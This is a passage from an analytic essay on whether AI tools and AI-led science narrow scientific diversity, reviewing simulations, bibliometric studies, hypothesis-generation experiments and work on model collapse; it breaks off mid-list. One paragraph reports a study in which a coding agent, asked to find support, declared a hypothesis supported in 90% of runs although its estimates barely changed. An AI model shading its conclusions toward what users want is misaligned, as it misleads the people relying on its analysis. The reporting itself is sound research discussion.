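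Weisberg and Muldoon offered a different case for variety in 2009. They modeled the possible approaches to a topic as a landscape that scientists explore without a map, with height representing scientific significance. Some of their simulated scientists followed approaches that others had found fruitful, while "mavericks" avoided approaches that others had already tried. The mavericks found the peaks more efficiently, and adding a few of them improved a community of followers. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) show in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search, and they trace the case for mixing strategies to errors in the original work. Their results give reason to doubt that a contrarian temperament should be rewarded for its own sake.

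Singer and Garzino Demo nevertheless base their argument for diverse teams of AI agents on this family of results. They add that such teams could let some agents take risks while others check carefully. They also cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which states that a group of problem-solvers with different methods can outperform a group of the individually best ones on a hard enough problem. They argue that none of these mechanisms depends on the problem-solvers being human.

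That is right about the mathematics, but the theorem needs solvers who get stuck in different places, and copies of one model may get stuck in the same ones. Zollman's mechanism may be easier to engineer. Human scientists publish and gossip, so nobody could limit them to sharing results around a ring for 1,977 rounds, but whoever runs a group of AI agents can decide which results each agent sees. They could also tell a few agents to keep testing the less promising option, which is closer to what Rosenstock and colleagues recommend and doesn't require withholding results from any agent.

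### AI advice in a simulated community

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) try to model AI in science more directly in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. An epistemic monoculture is a state in which most researchers use the same methods, assumptions or tools, and so share blind spots. The three philosophers asked when AI advice would produce a monoculture and when that monoculture would be harmful.

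An NK landscape, a tool from evolutionary biology, can represent a research strategy as N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain simulation method or a certain animal. Each decision's value depends on K others. If K is zero, a researcher can improve each decision separately. As K rises, a change that helps one team can hurt another that has made different choices, and a team can reach a strategy that no single change would improve even though a much better one exists. If N is 20, there are about a million possible strategies.

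Each simulated community had 100 agents, who started with random strategies and knew how well their current one worked. In each round an agent could do one of three things:

- copy the strategy of its most successful contact, if that strategy was better than its own;
- change one decision at random within its own area of expertise, and keep the change if it helped;
- ask an AI tool for advice, and follow it if it helped.

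The AI tool could advise only on the 10 computational decisions out of 20. The researchers varied how often agents used it, how much the computational decisions depended on the other 10, and how many decisions each agent could explore without help. They ran every combination 1,000 times and compared each with an otherwise identical community that had no AI.

At first the tool advised every agent to copy the computational decisions of whichever agent was doing best. This reduced diversity by 25% on average. Diversity here means the number of decisions on which pairs of agents differed, added up over the whole run, so it reflects both how varied the strategies were and how long the variety lasted.

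Results sometimes improved even when diversity fell. Uniform advice helped when at least 80% of the links between decisions fell within one half of the problem or the other, especially with low or moderate use. Agents could then adopt the best computational methods without disrupting the rest of their work, and they agreed sooner because they had found good solutions. When 70% or less of the links fell within a half, the advice brought almost no benefit, and heavy use did harm.

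Suppose the most successful team studying the gut drug uses a simulation calibrated on mice. The tool recommends the simulation to a team that works with human tissue, where it fits badly. That team tries it, finds that it makes things worse and drops it. The team loses only a round in which it could have explored something itself, but if many teams waste rounds this way, fewer new ideas emerge for others to copy. Fazelpour and colleagues identify this as one way uniform advice does harm. The other is that everyone adopts an early success and stops looking before anyone has found something better, much as happened to Ruth and Omar.

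Uniform advice produced early gains whatever the agents' expertise, but the gains were less likely to last in more expert communities. Agents who could explore only five of the 20 decisions kept a small advantage at the end, because the tool filled gaps in their abilities. For agents who could explore 15, the early gains often turned into losses. A field might therefore appear to benefit from AI for some time before falling behind where it would otherwise have been.

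The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, the tool copied the computational decisions of an agent drawn at random from the top tenth. This helped when the two halves were fully separate, and it preserved the gains even with heavier use. It did little when the halves depended on each other, because the advice still ignored each team's situation.

The personalised version of the tool told each agent which single computational decision to change, given the rest of its strategy. This worked much better than uniform advice. It brought gains in the entangled problems where uniform advice had failed, and at low rates of use it kept diversity at least as high as in communities without AI. To check that tailoring was responsible, the researchers also tested a tool that copied a whole block of decisions, as the uniform one did, but chose the block to suit each agent. It also did substantially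 better than uniform advice.

Personalised advice was weakest when the two halves were completely separate, where the randomised tool slightly outperformed it. The researchers suspected that choosing the best single change each time left agents stuck at the nearest decent solution. A tool that could recommend two changes at once did better, which supports this explanation. Results also improved when agents concentrated their own exploration on the decisions that the AI could not help with. This suggests that laboratories may do better to resist any temptation to move people towards whatever the AI already does well. Every kind of advice became less useful beyond some rate of use.

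### What these simulations cannot show

The agents in this simulation know at once whether a change has improved their strategy, so bad advice wastes one round and never misleads them. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do much more harm in real science, since researchers turn to AI most readily where they cannot judge its suggestions, and the damage may not surface for years. The simulation's assumption of instant feedback matters most for AI-led science, where a community whose AI systems also assess the results could adopt a mistake and believe it was doing well.

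The same assumption makes personalised advice look better than it is, because the tool has exact information about what each agent is doing and what each change would achieve. The researchers also tested a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But random mistakes are easy to reject when everyone can see the true score. A plausible mistake shared by five leading systems would be much harder to reject, and the simulation includes nothing like that. The agents also have no beliefs that a personalised tool could flatter, so the simulation cannot test whether tailored advice would entrench people's prejudices.

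The simulation also contains no criticism. Agents copy or ignore one another, but they never explain why another's strategy is wrong. The simulation can therefore measure the value of a laboratory that does something different, but not whether anyone would listen to that laboratory's objections.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that such models are most useful for identifying effects that might occur in real communities and deserve investigation. They mention two experiments with human groups that provide some evidence of an effect like Zollman's. In one, less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. This evidence is limited because solving puzzles for an hour is not much like researching a disease for a decade.

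Nobody knows how separable the problems of immunology or materials science are on the scale that Fazelpour and colleagues used. They point out that separability depends partly on standards and protocols. For example, a field can make its problems easier to split by agreeing on common formats. Without a measure of separability, a funder cannot tell whether uniform AI advice would help or harm its field. The 25% comes from simulated agents, so finding out whether real research has narrowed requires data on what scientists publish.

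## Is AI narrowing or widening what scientists study?

Much of the concern that AI will narrow research goes back to *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 paper by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. It describes two monocultures that AI tools might create. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI and neglect others. In a monoculture of knowers, researchers ask questions and interpret evidence from a single standpoint, with its values and assumptions.

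Some researchers have proposed replacing human volunteers in psychology experiments with language models, which could narrow research in two ways. Psychologists would tend to choose experiments that consist of typed questions and answers, because a model can take part in those. The model's answers would also reflect the people whose writing it learned from, even if the psychologists believed the answers represented everybody.

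Messeri and Crockett also argue that scientists may not notice the narrowing. Researchers can believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. If so, asking scientists whether their field has narrowed would reveal little. But the claim is also hard to refute if every denial can be dismissed as a failure to notice, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on scientists' impressions.

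### What scientists publish

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for that evidence in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, covering six natural sciences, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

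Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers, which helps account for the possibility that ambitious people adopt new tools sooner.

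Hao and colleagues measured how much ground the papers covered by using another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the numbers work like coordinates on a map. The researchers then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers from the same field and compared the "diameter" of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The AI papers covered less ground in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

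Hao and colleagues describe this result as a narrowing of the topics scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Adding 310,957 AI papers to 41 million others does not remove any topic from the literature, so science narrows only if researchers write AI papers instead of papers on topics that suit AI less well. This may be happening, since the career rewards for using AI are so large, but the 4.63% figure does not show it.

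Papers that share a tool may also look alike because they share it. It would help to know whether papers that use mass spectrometry, for example, also cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of their field. If they do, part of the gap is not specific to AI.

Hao and colleagues attribute the clustering to AI's need for data. Topics with plenty of data attracted far more AI research, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. They worry most about questions for which data are necessarily scarce, such as how natural phenomena began. They concede that crowding has benefits, because people working on the same problem can check and extend one another's results.

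However, the study suggests that these people often ignore one another. The reported 22% fall in engagement between scientists is based on citations. Hao and colleagues counted how often papers that cited the same earlier work also cited each other. In a sample of 590 million pairs, about 9% did. At that rate, ten papers that cite the same work would include about four linked pairs out of a possible 45, and a 22% drop would leave about three.

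Lower engagement could harm dissent more directly than lower coverage. A laboratory that disputes a popular result can reach other users of that result through citations between their papers, and if they don't read one another, its objection may go unnoticed. But lower engagement may also have a harmless cause. The papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited other work. Cancer researchers and plant biologists who use a tool from the same AI paper, for example, have little reason to cite one another.

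Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. Old, popular topics tend to have the most data, which may lead scientists who work on them to adopt AI. Those scientists might have kept just as close to familiar problems without it.

Most of the AI in the study was also much simpler than the systems that would run AI-led science. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and the neural networks used to analyse images. These tools cannot propose a project or write a paper. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern after 2023, when large language models spread, but they call that result preliminary. Their classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so a biologist who got her hypothesis from a chatbot and did not say so would count as not using AI.

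Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, focused on the change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. In medicine, which uses more AI, the range of topics expanded at first and then contracted.

They also looked for null claims, which are statements that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Before 2022, the share of papers with at least one null claim in the abstract was rising, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged scientists to report disappointing results. After ChatGPT's release the share fell sharply, and it fell more in medicine than in the social sciences.

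The timing suggests that ChatGPT may have played a role, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in those years. Researchers may also be doing the same studies and describing them differently. For example, a chatbot asked to make an abstract punchier may cut the sentence about what didn't work.

Null claims matter because many dissenters make them. For example, the laboratory that gave the gut drug to mice bred without the receptor found that removing the receptor made no difference to their recovery. Unpublished null results can also mislead a whole field. Suppose 20 laboratories measure an effect that is close to zero. By chance, about half will get a figure slightly above the true one and half slightly below. If many of the low figures go unpublished, the average of the rest is too high, and the published studies agree more closely than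 they should. Further studies don't correct the average if scientists filter them in the same way.

Bao and colleagues simulated this process and scored the accuracy of a field's estimates, with 1 meaning no error. A field that suppressed null results scored 0.47, compared with 0.76 for one that didn't. They assumed that wider use of AI would suppress null results and make researchers' errors more alike, so the simulation shows how much harm these effects could do but not whether they occur.

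### What AI systems suggest

The work scientists publish using AI depends on their habits as well as on the tools, so researchers have also tested the range of ideas that the models themselves produce.

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. An AI system extracted each paper's central question, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 language models only the question and background and asked them for hypotheses. Each participating author received five AI hypotheses about their own paper and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt them. The 6,749 participating authors returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

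Ordinary chat models gave similar answers to one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, produced a wider range of ideas, which also differed from the human authors' ideas. Bao and colleagues could not reach a robust conclusion about whether reasoning models are as varied as human scientists.

Every model, even those that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors, who rarely proposed them either. Bao and colleagues blame this mainly on the published record, where null results seldom appear. On this evidence, a model asked how the gut drug works would be unlikely to suggest that the receptor is irrelevant.

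Better records might help with this. Bisht and colleagues point to a 2016 study in which chemists trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. It was a small model for one kind of chemistry, but the study suggests that the missing evidence exists in laboratory notebooks and is useful when shared.

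Human preferences may limit variety even when a model offers varied ideas. Researchers in the survey were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This preference makes individual scientists less likely to try something new, but it could also keep their field from quickly converging on a chatbot's ideas.

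Automated selection seems less likely to protect variety. Bao and colleagues asked AI systems to rate the same hypotheses, and the correlation between the AI ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The AI ratings also clustered just above the middle of the scale, so a funder who used them to rank ideas would often be relying on very small differences in score.

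The experiment by Bisht and colleagues gives a more pessimistic view of the models' ideas. They used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model read 102 papers in materials science and biology and proposed ten hypotheses extending each paper. The researchers scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In materials science, two hypotheses about the same paper scored 0.72 on average if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39, so the method could distinguish between ideas.

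Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many really distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained:

| Ten hypotheses from | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Any models, about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

A scientist who consulted ten models instead of one would therefore gain less than one extra idea. Bisht and colleagues blame the final stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, because raters tend to prefer what is familiar. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, because the study did not compare the models with versions that skipped that stage.

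They also did not ask human scientists to do the same task. Most papers have a few obvious next steps, such as trying the method on a related material, and ten experts might well suggest the same ones. So the experiment shows that consulting more models adds little variety, but not that the models' suggestions are less varied than people's.

Bao and colleagues seem more hopeful about reasoning models, but the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bao and colleagues gave their models only a question and its background, while Bisht and colleagues supplied the whole paper, including its findings and often the authors' own ideas for what to do next. A model given those ideas will probably repeat some of them.

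The studies also made different comparisons. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models vary more than chat models do, while Bisht and colleagues found that switching to another company's model adds little variety. Both findings can be true, because reasoning models could range more widely than chat models and still resemble one another closely.

The choice of models and their settings may also matter. The five reasoning models in the study by Bao and colleagues came from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Bisht and colleagues ran their models at low or default reasoning effort and included some small, cheap ones, such as GPT-5 Nano. If models produce more varied ideas when they reason for longer, these settings would have hidden some of the variety.

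Neither study provides evidence that a laboratory can get varied hypotheses just by using models from several companies. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company produced more similar ideas than models from different companies. In materials science, Bisht and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.66 between models from the same company and 0.64 between models from different companies.

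Producing more ideas is no substitute for variety either. GNoME, an AI system that searches for new materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Two materials scientists later assessed whether the proposed materials were new, could be made and had a practical use. Bisht and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests.

### Many agents, one dataset

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of question. Analysts must choose what to measure, which cases to include and which statistical model to fit, and several options are often reasonable. In a study published in 2022, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so readers can see that the result depends on the method. If everyone used the same AI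 analyst, their estimates might agree and this dependence would go unnoticed.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents running on Anthropic's Claude models ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. Each agent worked alone on six questions, such as whether trading volume had grown. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons human analysts do. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had risen 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen 4.6%.

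The agents' choices depended heavily on the model. For one question, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one accepted measure of market efficiency, and every agent running on Claude Opus used another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. On questions with one obvious measure, the two companies' agents gave almost identical answers.

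A researcher who ran Opus a hundred times could therefore mistake its habits for agreement among a hundred analysts. Using several models would reduce this risk, although it did little to increase the variety of hypotheses. The difference may arise because analysts often choose between a few well-known options, so even a slight preference can lead nearly all of a model's agents to make the same choice.

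All 150 agents estimated trends with the same basic type of regression. None considered calculating relative changes, as 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had done. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions nudged the agents towards trends, so this uniformity may reflect the instructions as much as the models.

After the agents finished, an AI reviewer gave them written criticism and they revised their work. Although 42% changed what they measured, the spread of answers stayed almost the same. This does not mean that the review failed, since reviewers have no reason to push everyone towards one of two measures if both are legitimate. But the agents' changes followed no clear direction, so the review did not seem to help them separate better methods from worse ones.

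Seeing successful examples had a much stronger effect. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the spread of answers shrank by 80% to 99% among agents who moved to the same measure. Much of this looked like imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents who had used dollars switched to shares and 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars, and it is hard to see what argument could have persuaded both groups. In a simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, scientists also lost diversity when they copied whoever was doing best, but unlike Gao and Xiao's agents, they knew whether copying had helped.

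Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found more variety. They gave the immigration data to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran each 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses, nearly three times as many as Codex or the human teams, and often tried options that few of the humans had used. Both systems' estimates were broadly in line with the humans'.

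These were newer models than the ones Gao and Xiao used, and the task was different. The agents could also search the web without restriction, and the original study was published in 2022, so some of the variety in their methods may have come from the human teams. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that AI analysts inevitably settle on one method. In one sign of a shared habit across companies, both systems departed from the human teams in the same direction when they had to combine several survey questions into a single score.

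The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. A group of AI analysts can therefore use many methods and still agree on a conclusion because their users asked for it, and a study that counted only their methods would miss this agreement.

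Gao and Xiao propose a more systematic way to use AI to vary how data are analysed. In their system, one agent lists reasonable ways to analyse a published study's data, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs many of the rest, and a fourth checks the code. They ran 1,755 analyses on ten papers from a management journal. The system reproduced all ten original results, but for two papers none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The median cost was $56 a paper.

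That is a demanding test, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating it as a verdict on the papers. But it lets critics do what used to require dozens of volunteer research teams. A dissenter could use it to find which choices a consensus depends on before spending money on a new experiment. The system's main limitation is that it can only test methods its agents propose. It would not have helped with the market data if its agents, like the 150 agents, had never proposed the calculation that most human teams used.

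## How would science renew itself if dominant AI systems never retire?

Human researchers have fixed habits too, but they eventually retire and other people take their places. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a generation grows up with it, not because anyone persuades the opponents. People often shorten this idea, Planck's principle, to "science advances one funeral at a time".

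Planck complained that his 1879 doctoral thesis on thermodynamics had no effect on physicists, since Hermann von Helmholtz seemed not to have read it and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But according to *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botany article that retells the story, Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the new thermodynamics, so he came round within his own lifetime.

### Do scientists change their minds?

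In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most of those who accepted it had done so by 1869, and among them age had no relation to how quickly they accepted it. The small minority who held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. Age may explain the last holdouts, but the consensus changed within a decade because people changed their minds.

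Geologists fit Planck's principle even less well. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) describes a study that found older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, arguably because their jobs were more secure. But other evidence supports the principle. A study described by Diverse Education concluded that younger scientists are more tolerant of novelty in their work.

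These findings are compatible if scientists treat revolutions differently from everyday research. Once the evidence for a revolutionary theory is overwhelming, scientists of any age have a lot to lose by resisting it. In everyday research nobody has such evidence, so which ideas get tried can depend more on reputation and influence.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested Planck's principle in everyday biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death, an algorithm gathered other papers on similar subjects, regardless of who had written or cited them. This produced 3,076 small subfields.

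The researchers then built 31,142 comparison subfields in the same way, around similar papers by stars who were still alive. They compared the change in each dead star's subfield with the change in its comparison subfields over the same years, so that general trends in publishing would cancel out. They also left out the stars' own papers.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5.2%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their least-cited papers did not increase.

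The newcomers were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not rivals who had been waiting for the star to go. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from other fields. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star.

Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. This is supported by the finding that, after a star died, non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4% in the others. There was no sign of growth where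 many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons between subfields are weaker evidence than the main result, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

The study takes its title from Planck's principle but supports only part of the principle. The newcomers refreshed their subfields but did not overturn them. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young and was small for older ones. One would expect the reverse if fields had to wait for an old guard to die. The newcomers also did not publish more overall, since they wrote these papers in place of others. The study is better evidence that a dominant figure can keep outsiders away without trying to.

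### New people and old ideas

Newcomers may matter more than departures. Sobchuk and Beheim traced changes in the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940. They divided each change into the parts due to new authors arriving, old authors leaving and authors changing their own topics. Turnover mattered more than individual change, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Scientists, unlike novelists, can change their minds in response to experiments, so the proportions may be quite different in science.

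In any group, however, newcomers change the average view by their arrival rate multiplied by the difference between their average view and the existing one. If the two are the same, the average doesn't change no matter how fast newcomers arrive.

Johan Chu and James Evans found in 2021 that fields can stop changing even as many new people join them. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of top papers changed less from year to year, with new papers rarely joining it. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too many papers to read rely on the few that everyone knows.

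Researchers can cite a paper without believing it, and a large field's canon may be stable because its central papers are right. But if Chu and Evans are correct that publishing more papers entrenches the canon, AI could entrench it further by multiplying the number of papers.

### How an error could outlive the model that made it

How much new AI systems renew science depends on how much they inherit from their predecessors. AI models have much shorter careers than scientists, because companies replace their leading models within months. On a simple reading of Planck, AI-led science should therefore renew itself faster than any science before it. But if all five systems that attribute the gut drug's effect to the receptor retired next year, and their successors gave the same answer, the consensus would not change. Replacing only one of the five with a system that gave weight to the mouse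 result would bring more renewal. Successors can inherit a mistake in several ways.

Successive AI models learn from much the same books, papers and web pages, with newer material added, so an error can persist from one model to the next. One small example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It seems to have arisen when scanning software ran together two columns of a 1950s paper, and a translation mistake may later have put it into several Iranian papers. In 2025, researchers at Queensland University of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 produced the phrase when given suitable passages to complete, and that GPT-4o, released about four years later, still did.

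That error harmed nobody and was easy to recognise once somebody looked. A mistaken mechanism in an otherwise sensible paper would be much harder to find.

Models also favour the best-known ideas in their training texts. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of those on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Stronger prompting brought out more variety, but a large gap remained. Euclid's proof is correct, so this is evidence of narrowness, not error. It suggests that models would seldom give a minority explanation that is rare in their training texts.

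Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The preference generally did not pass between models with different starting points. The experiment did not test scientific mistakes, but it shows that a developer who checks the older model's text for errors may miss some of what the newer model learns from it.

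Rare information can also disappear. Suppose one in a hundred papers on the gut drug mentions the mice, and a model trained on those papers writes 100 new ones, each with the same chance of mentioning them. There is a 37% chance that none does. If that happens and the next model is trained only on the new papers, it cannot recover the result. Researchers call the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own outputs "model collapse". Knowledge collapse is the wider danger that a whole society's ideas shrink to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set.

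Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a variety of models slows this decline. They gave a fixed body of Wikipedia text to one small language model, or split it among two, four or 16 copies. After training, the models wrote continuations of passages from the text. The researchers pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them among the models as the next round's training data, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on.

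The single model did best at first, because it had the most data, but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. The group of four had the best average over ten rounds, and a larger group did best in a run of 20 rounds. Where there was little variety, larger models and more data made the decline worse. Mixing in 10% original text each round reduced the decline, but variety had a larger effect.

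Variety probably helps because one model can preserve what another has lost. The experiment is limited evidence about science, because the models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and differed only in which random slice of the same text they were trained on. A model that predicts Wikipedia well may also be wrong about a disputed mechanism.

**Literature written by AI.** The effect of AI-written papers on later models is harder to study, because real training data also include everything that humans wrote before. The paper about the mice would stay in the archive, but if AI systems wrote thousands of papers that took the receptor for granted, the next model's training data would contain the claim thousands of times and the objection once. Those papers would add no evidence, since none of them tested the claim. A reader who knew the field might notice this, but a model that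 learned from word patterns might treat the repetition as support. There is little direct evidence on how strongly this happens with scientific claims.

The few firms that build AI models outlast them, much as a star scientist's collaborators outlast the star. The same staff may choose the training data and tests for each new model, and developers commonly use existing models to grade new ones' answers during training. A new model that departed from the accepted explanation could therefore score lower.

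Hodel and West use a measure from ecology that helps show how much concentration matters. The effective number of models is exp(−Σ w ln w), where w is each model's share of the total. Eleven models with equal shares count as 11. If one model has 90% of the use in a field and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.7. Even that overstates the diversity, because the formula treats the models as fully distinct.

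### Does it help that AI has no career to defend?

A company can retrain or adjust a model in weeks, while a professor may defend a theory for 40 years. A model has no reputation or pension at stake, and it can read a new paper through a search tool without retraining. If a developer finds a mistake, one update can correct it for every user.

A further reason for optimism, given by King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is that AI systems can run experiments and change their hypotheses in response. He argues that nature is honest, meaning that it does not try to deceive anyone. His robot scientist, Adam, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, then revised the probability of each hypothesis. A system like that could abandon a wrong hypothesis however many papers supported it.

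This answer works well for errors that the system's experiments can expose. But Eddy Palmer also relied on experiments, and his choice of stain misled him. A robot that inherits an unsuitable test will get the same misleading result every time it repeats the experiment. King himself warns that AI scientists could "concentrate scientific power" and "automate error". Adam could also test only hypotheses that people had given it the means to express.

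If Azoulay and colleagues are right, the eminence of star scientists was enough to keep outsiders away, and the stars did not need to defend their positions. A dominant AI system could discourage young researchers in the same way, even though it has no career or ambitions. When a star dies, everyone in the field knows that something has changed, but outsiders have no such reason to try again when a company releases a new version of its system that gives the same answers.

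Fast retraining is an advantage, but somebody still has to supply the correction. Either a developer would have to conclude from the mouse result that the current answer was wrong, or other laboratories would have to repeat the result often enough to change the next model's training data.

### Keeping alternatives alive between generations

One remedy is to maintain separate lineages of models, with different starting points, training data and graders. The owl experiment suggests that different starting points keep some traits from passing between models, and the work of Hodel and West suggests that variety helps over many generations. But each of Hodel and West's models learned from the whole group's output, so their results support using varied models that learn from one another more than keeping models isolated.

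Variety can also be a disadvantage at first. In the experiment, a single model was ahead for the first two or three rounds, and a company preparing its next release has little reason to plan further ahead than that. Public funders might have to pay for model lineages that perform slightly worse now. They would also need to collect different data, such as unpublished failures from laboratory notebooks, because buying models from several companies seems to add little variety.

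A cheaper check would be to train a model only on texts from before a chosen date, which would exclude later AI-written papers, and compare it with a newer model. If the newer model gave the receptor explanation more weight although no laboratory had tested it in the meantime, repetition would be a likely cause. The model trained on older texts would still inherit the errors of its period. If its texts came from the decade before Palmer's study, for example, it would very probably attribute ulcers to acid. Old texts are also scarcer, which would make the model weaker in other ways.

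Under scheduled reassessment, a field would retest some of its settled claims at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone doubted them. There is reason to think retesting is worthwhile, because established medical practices that researchers chose to test often failed, although claims picked by schedule would probably fail less often. A field with 1,000 settled claims that retested 20 a year would take 50 years to get through them all, so it would have to prioritize claims that much other research depends on.

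AI could lower the cost of reanalysing old data, as Gao and Xiao's system did. New experiments would remain expensive, so an administrator might be tempted to have an AI system reread the literature instead. For the gut drug, the system would mostly be reading the simulations that had produced the receptor explanation, and would probably confirm that explanation. Breeding another group of mice without the receptor would take months, but the result would not depend on what earlier models had written.

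## What makes criticism effective, and can AI-led science meet those conditions?

If somebody bred more mice without the receptor and they also recovered, the result would still change little unless other researchers responded to it. The American philosopher Helen Longino wrote the best-known account of how a scientific community should treat its critics. She presented it in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and revised it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), long before AI systems wrote papers.

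### Why objectivity belongs to communities

Longino argues that data alone cannot support one hypothesis and exclude every alternative, because scientists describe their data in different terms from the hypotheses they test. Researchers bridge this gap with background assumptions. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted ancient chipped stones as hunting tools, while others who emphasised women's gathering interpreted the same kinds of stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

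Scientists can test some of their background assumptions, but each test relies on further assumptions, and eventually they reach some for which they have no evidence. A researcher can't easily question an assumption she doesn't notice making, and colleagues who share it are unlikely to point it out. As Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains, communities whose members hold different assumptions are better placed to spot and revise them. Longino therefore treats objectivity as something communities achieve by criticising one another's assumptions. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she denies that any higher authority exists that could judge those assumptions from outside.

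If she is right, greater intelligence alone would not make an AI system objective. The simulations behind the receptor explanation might assume, for example, that the gut drug acts on only one target. If all five leading systems learned that assumption from the same papers, none would be likely to question it, however well it reasoned.

Longino uses the name "transformative criticism" for criticism that can change a community's beliefs and background assumptions. She gives four conditions for it:

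- recognised venues where people can publish criticism;
- uptake, meaning that the community revises its views or answers the objection;
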